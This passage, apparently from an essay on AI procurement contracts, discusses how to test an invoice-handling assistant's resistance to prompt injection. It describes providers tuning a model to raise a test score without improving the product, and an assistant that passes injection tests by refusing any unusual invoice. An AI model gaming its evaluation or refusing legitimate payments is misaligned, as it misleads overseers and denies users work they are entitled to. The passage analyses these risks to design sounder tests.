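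Many integrators lack the bargaining power to make a large provider promise a rate. They can still ask for an accurate description of the published test, notice of new versions and a right to stay on the old version for a time. These terms are less of a burden on the provider, and the integrator can run its own acceptance test before each upgrade.

A more serious objection is that the provider will tune the model to the agreed test. The integrator is paying for some of that tuning. If the provider trains the model to read blurred invoices because the test contains many of them, customers with blurred invoices benefit. Tuning is harmful when it raises the score without improving the product. The network warns that automated grading can lead testers to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

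Secret, regularly replaced prompts make it harder for a provider to learn the answers, but they don't stop it from raising the score at the expense of something the test doesn't measure. An assistant could resist nearly every injection by refusing to act on any unusual invoice. The clause should pass the assistant only if it resists the attacks and completes, say, at least 98% of legitimate payments in the same test. The integrator should also keep checking live invoices. If the test score improves for three quarters while the live error rate stays the same, the parties need a new test, and the contract should let either of them ask for one.
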